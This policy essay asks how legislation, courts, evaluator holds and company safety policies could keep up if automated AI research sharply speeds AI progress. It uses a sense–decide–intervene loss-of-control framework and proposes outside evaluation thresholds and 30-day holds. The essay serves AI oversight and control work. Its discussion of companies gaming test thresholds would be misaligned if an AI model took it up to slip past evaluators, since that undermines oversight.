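GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* warns that AI systems that build better AI systems could compress years of progress into months. Legislation can take years. California took almost two years to get from its first major AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed, to a law in force. The European Commission drafted the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and could not enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models until more than five years later.

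*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) offers a helpful way to compare the checks. It argues that staying in control requires a working loop of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. The loop can fail at any step, including when the intervention comes too late. Suppose that capability, however measured, doubles every year. By the time a two-year law takes effect, AI is four times as capable as when drafting began. If capability doubles every three months instead, it is 256 times as capable. The same change in doubling time raises the factor only from about 1.3 to 2.5 for a four-month evaluation like Apollo's, and from 1.03 to 1.11 for a 14-day hold.

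Elections and new statutes would therefore do little if AI development suddenly accelerated. Americans don't elect another Congress until November 2028, and lawsuits for damages would come later still. Existing powers would be more useful, such as the European Commission's power to recall a model, or a court's power to issue an injunction where the law already sets out a duty. Evaluators inside the companies could notice trouble within days, but at present they can only write about it.

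*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds that the companies' policies set capability thresholds, including for automated AI research, and commit them to act when a model reaches one. But the companies can rewrite those policies, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to stop training. A law could fix some thresholds in advance and specify what must happen at each. For example, once AI leads half of a company's research, the law could bar any new model from working on its successor until outside evaluators have examined it. This would be less drastic than it sounds, because Anthropic has already introduced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models for research, according to EconoTimes.

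Thresholds written in 2027 will sometimes be wrong by 2028, and companies will be tempted to produce test results just below them. Failing to hold a dangerous model is more serious than needlessly delaying a safe one by a few weeks, because a company can't take back a model once its weights are public or it has trained its successor. The greater danger is that a quick check concentrates power in a few people. To limit this, evaluators could hold a model for 30 days on their own authority, after which an elected official would have to extend the hold publicly or let it lapse. A government that wanted the model badly enough would let the hold lapse, but the evaluators' findings would already be public.
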